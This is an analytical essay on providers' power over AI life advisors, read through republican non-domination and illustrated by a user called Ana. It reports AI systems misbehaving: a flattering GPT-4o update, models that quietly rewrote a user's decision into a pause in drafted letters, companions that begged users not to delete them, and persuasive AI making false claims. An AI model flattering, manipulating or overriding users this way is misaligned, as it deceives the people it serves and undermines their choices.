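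One way to change an AI advisor is to train it further. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual method. People judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the company trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Companies now also train models on examples generated from a written statement of how the model should behave. A provider that rewrote this statement to favour caution could make its advisor more sceptical of plans to leave a secure job.

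A provider can also change only the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which users normally don't see. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, gave one model several sets of instructions before it advised people about their health, careers or relationships. The model made slightly more suggestions relative to how much it wrote when told to be practical, and slightly fewer when told to put safety first.

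Many advisors also store facts about a user and her past conversations, and how they use this information depends heavily on the model. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models discuss a business decision with a simulated executive over ten rounds. The executive had removed a senior employee, and at the end he asked for a letter or announcement that went against the view he had been moving towards. GPT-5.5 supplied it in all 45 of its runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4, mostly because it first asked him to explain or reconsider. Without the earlier conversation, all five models that Yang retested, including these two, supplied it every time. These models come from different companies, but a provider could change an advisor just as much by replacing its model, even if the stored information stayed the same.

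Finally, a provider can withdraw a model or close the whole service.

Two well-known examples involve OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions. In August 2025 it launched a successor, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers.

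OpenAI's users had some influence both times it backed down, since subscribers could cancel and complaints were embarrassing. But they did not have control, because they had no vote and nobody independent to appeal to. They depended on the company's willingness to relent.

The April update also shows that providers can change their advisors in ways they don't intend. OpenAI did not set out to make its model flatter users. For Pettit, a dominator can interfere *at will*, and an accident is not an act of will. If providers could only change their advisors blindly, they would be less like masters, because they would endanger users without having any say over what those users do. But providers can also change advice deliberately. The instructions in Luettgau and colleagues' experiment changed the advice in the intended direction, though not by much.

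Users noticed the flattery quickly because it was obvious. They could miss a subtler change, as most participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment missed the writing assistant's bias.

### Why this power may count as domination

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that the power of AI developers is domination in the republican sense. She distinguishes the "shapers" of an AI system, who develop and deploy it, from the "affected", who use it or live with its results. She gives three reasons for thinking that the shapers dominate the affected:

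- The shapers make the important decisions about the system, and these decisions affect everyone else.
- AI systems are often "black boxes", whose results are hard to explain, so it is also hard to hold anyone to account for them.
- Wider social structures strengthen the shapers and make it harder for other people to challenge what they decide.

Maas is right to rest her conclusion on all three reasons together, because the first alone would not be enough. An engineer who designs a bridge makes decisions that affect everyone who crosses it, but she works to published standards and an inspector checks her calculations. Maas needs the other two reasons to show that developers lack such checks.

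Maas is mainly concerned with AI in areas such as healthcare and public administration, and her reasons don't all apply equally to Ana. The first clearly applies, since the provider, not Ana, decides how the advisor will behave. The second does too, because if her advisor became less enthusiastic about teaching, she could not tell whether the company had changed it or it was responding to something she had said. The third applies less well. A hospital patient has no say in which system the hospital buys, whereas Ana picked her advisor and could pick another, though switching would have drawbacks.

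*Digital Domination* gives a further reason to doubt that anyone effectively checks these companies. They operate across borders, so no single state can easily hold them accountable, and they release new products faster than states can regulate them. A company that offers an AI advisor in a hundred countries presents the same difficulty as the social media companies the paper discusses.

States can restrict providers, though. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) notes that Italian regulators banned Replika, an AI companion app, in 2023. A provider that must answer to such a regulator has less uncontrolled power than Ana's provider does. But if Ana has no way to influence or challenge the regulator's power, she has gained a second body that can take her advisor away. On Pettit's view, regulation makes her freer only if citizens have enough control over the regulator.

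Maas's conclusion therefore needs both facts and a moral premise. A contract can show that a company is entitled to change an advisor without notice, and the company's internal records can show whether it has done so. This evidence can't establish that Ana has a complaint even if the company never makes such a change. Maas takes that claim from republican theory, which Carter and Kramer could reject while accepting everything she says about how companies develop AI.

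### How well AI can persuade

The power to change an advisor would matter much less if advisors had little effect on people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a demanding test of AI's persuasive ability, based on four experiments with 6,923 paid online participants.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a stance on a British policy issue. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated the stance again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table compares how far AI and four groups of human persuaders shifted participants' agreement, relative to the control group.

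| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even after this coaching, they trailed the AI by about 4 points.

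The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Whether participants thought a partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

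In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

So the companies that run these models have a strong means of influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could still decide which positions it argues for. Ana's provider could instruct her advisor to argue for staying in law. The advisor might well influence her with a few dozen claims about teachers' pay and lawyers' pensions, some of them false.

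But an opinion about a policy is different from a wish to change one's life. Someone who has thought about teaching for years presumably has firmer views about it than most people have about an issue a researcher picked for them. The participants were also talking to strangers. An advisor that Ana has trusted for years might influence her more than a stranger would, or less if a sudden change of tone made her suspicious.

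Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the policies again, and the AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations. The researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or add up. Ana's provider would have hundreds of conversations with her, and it might not need a lasting effect. If she lost interest in teaching during the one month when applications were open, that could set her back a year.

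### Steering a choice without winning an argument

An advisor can also affect what someone does by recommending the wrong product or by carrying out her decision badly. The University of Bayreuth (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between investment providers, one of which was always cheaper overall. Some chose alone, while others had help from an AI chatbot, a bank's AI chatbot or a human adviser, and the researchers made the advice either correct or biased. Participants earned more for better choices, which gave them a reason to be careful. Joshua Greubel, one of the researchers, concludes that AI advice helps a great deal when it is right and can strongly steer people in the wrong direction when it is biased.

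That is good evidence about decisions with a correct answer. Ana's decision has no cheapest option, so nobody could measure how far a biased advisor had misled her by the money she lost. She would also find a bias harder to discover, since she has no bill to check the advice against.

Yang tested what happens when an assistant quietly alters a document. 360 American adults imagined they had invested in a start-up, and used an AI assistant to write a letter encouraging others to invest. After a setback, they all chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. For 60 of them, the assistant instead wrote a letter announcing a *suspension*. Three quarters of these participants sent it, including 11 who said their final intention was to cancel.

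The assistant changed what those 11 did without changing what they wanted. Others who sent the letter may have come to prefer a suspension, or may not have cared much about the difference because the money was imaginary. The assistant's replies were scripted, so this experiment shows how people respond to such a letter, not how often a real advisor would write one. In separate tests, though, Yang asked the six models to write to a company's board about a founder's decision, made during the conversation, to stay private. In 36 of 90 runs, the message replaced that decision with a pause, a delay or a plan to go public later.

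Ana's advisor could do something similar by writing a request for a year's leave when she asked it to draft her resignation. Her wish to teach would be as much her own as before, but the letter would not express it. A provider's power over an advisor therefore threatens both users' preferences and their ability to act on them, and the threat grows as users let the advisor write and act for them.

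### Whether people follow the advice

Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied how people respond to advice about their own lives. They cite estimates that up to a fifth of people who use language models regularly ask them for personal advice. In their experiment, 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent reported whether they had followed the advice.

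Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. More than 60 per cent followed advice even when it would have serious consequences, take a lot of time or be hard to undo. About 65 per cent followed advice about careers, compared with 73 per cent for health. When the model had access to personal information about a participant, the proportion who followed its advice rose from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. This is a small gain, but Ana's advisor knows far more about her than GPT-4o could learn from a few questionnaires.

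Following advice did not clearly make people better off. People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse right afterwards than those who discussed hobbies, but by the second session there was no difference.

The experiment does not establish that three quarters of people do what an AI tells them. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have exaggerated to please the researchers. Participants may also have followed the advice because it was sensible or because they already planned to do what it recommended. No group received the same advice from a friend or a doctor, so the experiment cannot show that people trust AI more than they trust other people. It also involved a single conversation with one model, and the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies.

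Other evidence suggests that people do consider the reasons an AI gives. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues, who varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. When the justification was poor, few people adopted the advice. In Westlund's terms, many users may be ready to answer for the advice they take. But the experiment is less reassuring if a provider wants to steer people, because a persuasive model could give plausible reasons for bad advice.

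### Handing over one's judgement

People can follow advice and still think for themselves. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude, from one week of December 2025, for signs that people were giving up thinking for themselves. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude classify the conversations.

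They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. Because they could not observe what people valued, they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, using signs such as a user repeatedly asking Claude whether she was a good person or letting it make important decisions for her.

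Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in personal matters, appearing in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, and Claude supplied the exact wording and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending each message. Users seemed to send the messages with few or no changes.

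The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user returning to say that she regretted a message because "it wasn't me". They found distorted actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent, but detected no distorted value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell Claude. But a user whose transcript looks worrying may have thought the matter over carefully after closing the app.

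Sharma and colleagues measured "potential" for disempowerment by how people and Claude behaved in conversation, so their measure does not capture influence that a provider has but does not use. Their illustration of potential is a doctor who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what she knows about her health, but who need not misuse this position. That sounds much like Ana's provider. But a user who asked Claude to help her work out her own values, and got several points of view in reply, would show no potential for disempowerment, although Anthropic could change her Claude as easily as anyone else's. The low rates are therefore not evidence that few users are in Ana's position, because everyone who uses an advisor is subject to its provider's power to change it, even though only some rely on it heavily.

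For the same reason, research on conversations cannot show whether Ana is worse off than Bea. Their transcripts match word for word, so anyone who thinks Ana is worse off has to defend that view by argument.

The study also suggests how an advisor might encourage dependence without anyone planning it. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. A company that trained its model to win approval could therefore produce an advisor that takes over people's decisions. The proportion of such conversations also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the change may partly reflect which users chose to give feedback.

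Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked more closely at a much smaller group, 110 adults who used the companion apps Replika and Character.AI and donated their conversations. They consider turning to an AI for comfort a problem, which they call "overreliance", only when it is increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy, for example because she defers to the AI on important judgements.

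They found at least one behaviour associated with overreliance in 63.2 per cent of 114 conversations, excluding role-play. A single instance was enough for a conversation to count, and such behaviour appeared in fewer than one in ten of the users' messages. Signs of harm to the user or her relationships appeared in about a dozen conversations (10.5 per cent). Overreliance often occurred alongside harm, but the study cannot show that it caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may be more prone to both.

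These users also differ from Ana in having chosen products designed for companionship, and they were willing to show researchers their private conversations. Still, Nguyen and colleagues describe a pattern relevant to her case, in which some users became less confident in their own judgement. Govier and Mackenzie would count this as a loss of autonomy.

### What it costs to lose an advisor

Companion apps also provide the best evidence that people find it hard to part with an AI. In February 2023 the company behind Replika stopped its companions from doing erotic role-play, and many users complained that the companion they knew was gone.

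*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) investigates reactions to such changes. In one experiment, 302 users of AI companions imagined that theirs had received an update. Some read that it thought and acted as before, some read about a change that affected their relationship with it, and others read about a change that did not, such as more sophisticated language. They then answered questions about whether they would mourn, whether they would value the companion less, and whether it would still be the same companion.

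Random assignment lets the researchers attribute differences in people's answers to the kind of update they imagined. But people are often poor at predicting their own grief, and may mourn a companion for much less time than they expect. Pasandi and Pasandi cite research on Replika as causal evidence that the company's changes measurably damaged users' mental health, but an experiment about an imaginary update could not establish that by itself.

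Reports from people who actually lost a companion are more direct evidence. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the closure of another app, Soulmate, in which users described losing a relationship and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. These reports show that the loss can be severe, but not how often it is, because people who hardly noticed the closure had less to report.

Companions may also actively make it harder for users to leave. Yang collected 118 public accounts of AI systems that resisted or questioned what their users wanted, or that drew on past conversations in other ways. In some accounts, companions begged users not to delete them, and one user postponed a deletion after the companions cried and pleaded. Yang selected the accounts to illustrate such behaviour, so they cannot establish how often it happens. But they show that the difficulty of leaving can depend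 on how a product behaves, and therefore on its provider's decisions.

Ana's difficulty is more practical. She would lose years of notes and have to rearrange her work, and we can learn little from research on grief about how hard that would be for her. She may also be fond of her advisor, but if so, Bea is fond of hers too, and affection might keep both women from switching. Bea might still miss her old advisor if she switched, but she could move her notes in an afternoon.

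## What it would take for users to control an AI advisor

Bea's protections are rules about what her provider may do. Another approach is to design the advisor to serve only its user. The philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025) proposes such an advisor in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, and his exchange with Matthieu Queloz tests how far design alone can protect someone from domination.

### An advisor that reasons from the user's own values

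A generic advisor bases its advice on fixed values, such as those of a utilitarian or a Calvinist, however long someone uses it. Lang prefers a personalized advisor, which helps a user live by her own values. It collects information from her, for instance through a long questionnaire, and builds one model of her as she is and another of the person she wants to be. Its advice is meant to narrow the gap between the two.

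Suppose a user once told her AI advisor that she wanted to be a vegetarian, and it reminds her of this when a host offers her meat. She replies that she no longer cares. The advisor may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may be making an excuse. If the advisor always accepts what she says, it will indulge her excuses, but if it never does, it will hold her to values she no longer holds.

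Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the user and the advisor each have to give reasons. If the user's values seem to have changed suddenly, greatly and for no clear reason, the advisor asks her for a fuller explanation than it would for a small change. She has to show only that the new values really are hers now, not that they are right. The advisor cannot veto what she does, but it can decline to update its model of her until she has shown this.

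Lang wants this arrangement to leave decisions with the user. He is partly answering Queloz's earlier worry that a personalized advisor tries to predict what a person has to decide for herself. Queloz (2025) argues in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* that generic and personalized advisors are both limited because values do not form a tidy system. Lang agrees with Queloz that AI can help people bear the burden of deciding but should not relieve them of it.

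Lang also admits that an advisor could change the values it is supposed to describe. A user who trusts it too much might accept a false claim about herself and then change to fit it. He would let users choose how strongly their advisors try to influence them, with a cautious setting as the default.

### The 132 earlier occasions

Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, replies that co-reasoning does not make the two sides equal in power. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) quotes a passage in which Queloz imagines a dispute about what a user really values. The advisor can tell her that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, that her behaviour shows a stable pattern, and that what she says now is an outlier. The advisor may be wrong, but she may find it hard to resist because she cannot match its memory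 or analysis.

Queloz draws on Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", a political theory that puts preventing the worst evils ahead of achieving the greatest good. The evil he has in mind is that someone could use these advisors to manipulate people who have much less power. He also fears that personalization will turn injustices into private projects. A nurse on an understaffed ward might ask how to cope and receive a plan for becoming more resilient, when what she needs is more colleagues. He proposes three political constraints:

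- **The priority of non-domination.** Protecting users from domination matters more than helping them become who they want to be.
- **The public contestability of operative norms.** People must be able to challenge the standards by which advisors work.
- **The recognition of non-personalizable civic burdens.** Some problems belong to citizens together, as the staffing of the nurse's ward presumably does, and an advisor should not treat them as hers alone.

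Lang answers that his advisor, once paired with a user, should take data only from her. Other people could then influence it only through the assumptions it needs in order to reason at all, such as rules of logic, standards of evidence and a theory of how values change. He suggests users may need to be told about some of these. As for the 132 occasions, he thinks overwhelming evidence *should* be hard to resist. If thirty friends and relatives produced the same evidence, or the user found the pattern in her own journals, she ought to take it just as seriously.

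Lang is right that strong evidence isn't oppressive in itself. But the advisor keeps the records, selects from them and interprets them, whereas thirty friends are separate witnesses who can contradict one another, and a woman reading her own journals can see which entries she is skipping. If the advisor told Ana that she had wanted to become a partner in her firm on 132 occasions, she would need to know whether there were 200 others when she hadn't wanted to. The records also show only what she used to want, so she could accept that they are accurate and still have changed her mind.

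The provider is a bigger problem, because a company that limits an advisor to data from its user can usually remove the limit. Lang accepts that bad actors are likely to design advisors as tools of domination, and says that his design should prevent outside interference "if honored". He treats getting companies to comply as a separate matter, and thinks it would be hard to verify that an advisor is not "a Trojan horse for third-party values". He also agrees that non-domination should come first and supports public contestability, though he has some doubts about how much democratic control Queloz wants. He refuses only to let the advisor push its user towards Shklar's outlook, because the advisor would then no longer be personalized.

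After these concessions, Lang's proposal describes what a well-behaved provider would build. Ana's advisor could meet all his specifications today, since her provider has never interfered with it, and she would still be under the provider's power. *Guardian Angels* (2026) has the same problem. It proposes AI models that imitate a single user's personality, values and preferences, on the theory that an agent is more likely to serve someone faithfully if it resembles her as closely as possible. But the provider can edit even a faithful copy of Ana's values if that copy is stored on the provider's computers.

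### Five remedies

The table applies Pettit's standard, control that does not depend on the powerful party's goodwill, to five remedies, assuming that the law enforces each one.

| Remedy | Power the provider loses | Power that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes, with the option of keeping the old version | To alter the advisor secretly or force an alteration on the user | To withdraw the old version once the duty to keep it ends |
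| Portable memory and rival providers | To hold on to the user because leaving would cost her too much | To alter the advisor while she stays; her next provider may have the same power |
| A right to contest | To have the last word in a dispute | To act first, and to make changes she never discovers |
| Independent audit | To alter the advisor without any outsider finding out | To do whatever the auditors don't test for or nobody can punish |
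| A system the user runs herself | To alter or withdraw the advisor at all | None over her copy, though its training may already have biased it |

Notice alone is of limited use because a provider may not know what a change will do, as with OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users. Letting Ana keep the old version protects her better, since she can refuse a change she doesn't understand. It also takes away the provider's discretion over how her advisor behaves. *Digital Domination* reports a similar argument about government, by Sparks and Jayaram, that algorithms can reduce domination by removing the need for human discretion in applying laws. But old versions go out of date, and the provider has to keep running them. If the law required this for only two years, Ana would lose the protection when they ended.

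Portable memory makes it easier for users to leave an AI advisor. Ana could take her notes to a rival service, but she couldn't take the model that uses them, and the models in Yang's tests handled the same history very differently.

Switching providers may also leave Ana no freer. If every provider can secretly alter its advisor, she would still be subject to that power, just as a slave who could choose a new master every year would still have a master. The new advisor may even have the same weaknesses as the old one. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, warns that models trained on the same data can be so alike that outsiders could exploit them in the same way.

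Competition can still restrain the powerful. An employer has to be careful with a worker who has three other job offers, because she will notice if he makes unreasonable demands and leave. Ana, however, would not notice if her provider altered her advisor, so the provider would not risk losing her by doing so. Being able to leave protects her only if she also has some way of knowing when to go. Bea has such a way of knowing, which makes her ability to switch in an afternoon much more valuable. She would be safer still if at least one rival provider gave its users control over changes.

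A right to contest also depends on what people can find out. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Legibility, answerability, and refusal* argues that a right exists "in name only" if a person cannot see, argue or exercise it. It says people should be able to learn, in ordinary language, what an automated system has inferred about them and why. Koralus explains why personalization makes this harder. People can discuss whether a warning label on a bottle is a good idea because they all see the same label, but users who each get different advice have no shared experience to discuss. Ana might suspect that her advisor had become more negative about teaching, but she could not easily tell whether it was treating other lawyers the same way.

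Queloz wants the public, and not only the individual user, to be able to challenge an advisor's norms. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines the fear that experts who choose an AI's values impose them on its users. It sets out what someone would have to show in order to defend democratic control as a protection against illegitimate coercion:

1. An AI's built-in constraints can coerce its users.
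2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. Leaving the choice to experts could not prevent the illegitimate coercion.

A republican needs less, because domination does not require coercion. But democratic control would not put Ana in charge of her advisor, since she would be one voter among millions, as she is with any law. Pettit thinks people can be free under laws they control in this way, so he could accept a similar arrangement for the standards that apply to every advisor. It is less clear that a majority should decide how Ana's advisor talks to her about her career.

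Auditors could supply evidence that individual users lack. They could ask an advisor the same questions before and after a change, or set up hundreds of test accounts for fictional lawyers who want to teach. Users can run smaller checks themselves. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026), on AI-assisted research, suggests that users ask a question before revealing which answer they favour, then reveal it and ask whether the analysis changes. It also recommends asking the same question from a personalized account and a temporary one. Such checks might show Ana that her advisor was telling her what she wanted to hear. They would not reveal a bias the provider had introduced for all users, because both accounts would share it.

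Auditing is a weak check if nobody can act on the results. And if the provider chooses and pays the auditor, Ana has to rely on the goodwill of both.

Ana would have the most control if she ran the advisor herself. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download, and once Ana has a copy on her own computer, its maker cannot alter it or take it away. Koralus similarly wants users to own the critical parts of their systems, with no unauthorized changes or interruptions of service. He also suggests separating what the system stores about users from the computing that produces its answers, so that they could use better models as they appeared without giving up their privacy.

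The maker may still have trained the model to discourage people from leaving secure jobs. If so, the maker has already influenced Ana, though it no longer has any power over her copy. Her wish to stay in law might then be less her own even though nobody dominates her through the advisor, which is the reverse of her original position. Also, if Ana cannot maintain the system and her brother does it for her, he gains some of the power that the provider lost.

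### Correcting a chooser or questioning her

These remedies help most if the user can tell good advice from bad. Even with full notice of an update, she may have no idea whether to accept it. Two proposals about what advisors should do for people with imperfect judgement are in tension on this point.

In *Brave New World?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) begins with people's mistakes. Many give too much weight to immediate costs, so they might turn down a fuel-efficient car that costs $800 more, although it would save them $8,000 over ten years. Sunstein proposes "Choice Engines", which ask a person about herself and her preferences and then recommend what to choose. An AI-powered engine could point out the savings and rank the car as the best one for her.

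Sunstein wants such help to be personal because general measures often miss the people who need them. Warning labels on sugary drinks, for example, have less effect on people with poor self-control than on others. He distinguishes degrees of paternalism. A moderately paternalistic engine for choosing a pension might ask "are you sure?" and require several clicks to pick a plan with high fees, while a highly paternalistic one might forbid that choice. He favours a high degree of freedom of choice, and argues in *Liberal AI* (2026) that Choice Engines can respect both autonomy and dignity. He also warns that self-interested people could use them to manipulate consumers, and calls for legal safeguards.

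Koralus concludes that many personalized nudges make sense only if someone other than the user largely controls the AI. A health agency may put a gruesome warning on a bottle, but few people would buy an advisor that kept showing them warnings they hated.

His alternative is an advisor that works like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the main questions but does not try to convert her. The aim is what he calls "erotetic equilibrium", in which a person's judgement would stay the same whichever further relevant questions she considered. Suppose someone in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. If she would make the same choice after thinking about her health and the delivery time, her judgement is in equilibrium. If a banner about today's most popular dish makes her worry about missing out, and she orders that instead, she would probably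 change her mind on reflection.

Sunstein's engine might tell Ana that she is giving too much weight to one bad month at the firm and too little to thirty years of lower pay. Koralus's advisor would ask what she would miss about law, and whether she would still want to teach if her first class were difficult. The second approach leaves more of the thinking to her, but the choice of questions can also steer her. An advisor that asked about her mortgage every evening and never about the children would be pushing her towards law. Koralus recognises that questions can manipulate, so he requires the advisor to aim at the truth. That requirement covers only how the advisor behaves. If her provider could replace its questions overnight, Ana would be as dominated as before, so Koralus also needs his separate demands for ownership and control.

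The Cosmos Institute, which also funded Koralus's paper, raises a different objection to Sunstein in *Brave New Nudge*. It argues that the right to ignore a Choice Engine means little if people stop exercising their judgement. Each time the engine chooses better than a user would, she has more reason to defer to it, and deferring gives her less practice at choosing. After ten years she can still refuse its recommendations, but she may have no good basis for refusing. The engine also needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. Someone who spends her savings on a year abroad may be neglecting her future, or she may care more about the year abroad. In *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, the ethicist Muriel Leuenberger similarly worries that people who constantly use AI to find a career they like may forget how to do it themselves.

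The Cosmos Institute cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students using ChatGPT did 48 per cent better on practice problems but 17 per cent worse in an exam without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss, which supports a design like Koralus's. But the students were learning mathematics, so the results don't show that adults would lose the ability to judge what matters to them.

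Sunstein could also reply that some skills, like mental arithmetic, are not worth keeping up. That may be true of choosing a refrigerator, but it is less plausible of making a decision like Ana's.

Other people can exercise some control on behalf of a user with poor judgement, as medical boards do for patients. A users' association could test updates and refuse the bad ones, provided that its members could replace its officers. It could tell Ana whether a new version was biased against teaching, but to judge whether teaching would suit her, she would still need her own judgement and people who know her.

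### What the law gives users

*Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025) discusses the case for a right not to be manipulated. The European Union's AI Act comes close to creating such a right. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

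A ban with such penalties is an external check of the kind Pettit requires, but it covers only part of the power that Ana's provider has. If the company made her advisor exaggerate how stressful teaching is, it might be using a deceptive technique, but it would be harder to prove that she had suffered significant harm by staying in a well-paid job as a lawyer. She would also have to notice something wrong before she could complain.

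An older European law, the Digital Content Directive of 2019, does more for someone in her position. It covers digital services that consumers pay for and many that they get in exchange for personal data. A provider may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service as agreed only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, and it must tell the user clearly. If a change makes the service more than slightly worse for her, the provider must normally notify her in advance, and she can cancel free of charge within 30 days unless the provider lets her keep the unchanged version at no extra cost.

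These rights are close to Bea's. But the provider makes the first judgement about whether a change is for the worse, and a slightly more cautious career advisor might look like an improvement to everyone except Ana. Leaving would also be only partly easier. European data protection law lets her transfer her personal data to another company, but this generally covers only data she has provided, not what the first company has inferred about her. She could take her messages but might lose the advisor's picture of who she wants to be.

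China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, grew out of concern about emotional dependence. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. It required providers to let users leave easily, to remind them to take a break after two hours, and to handle the withdrawal of features properly, for example by announcing it in advance. It also prohibited manipulating users into unreasonable decisions. Such duties would help someone attached to an AI companion more than they would help Ana, whose advisor might not count as human-like in this sense. They also leave providers free to make many changes that don't manipulate users.

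If Ana lived in the European Union, she might already be entitled to some of the notice that Bea gets. She would be unlikely to insist on it, because she has never thought about her provider's power. But a consumer organisation could take the provider to court over its treatment of users like her, even if she had never heard of the right.
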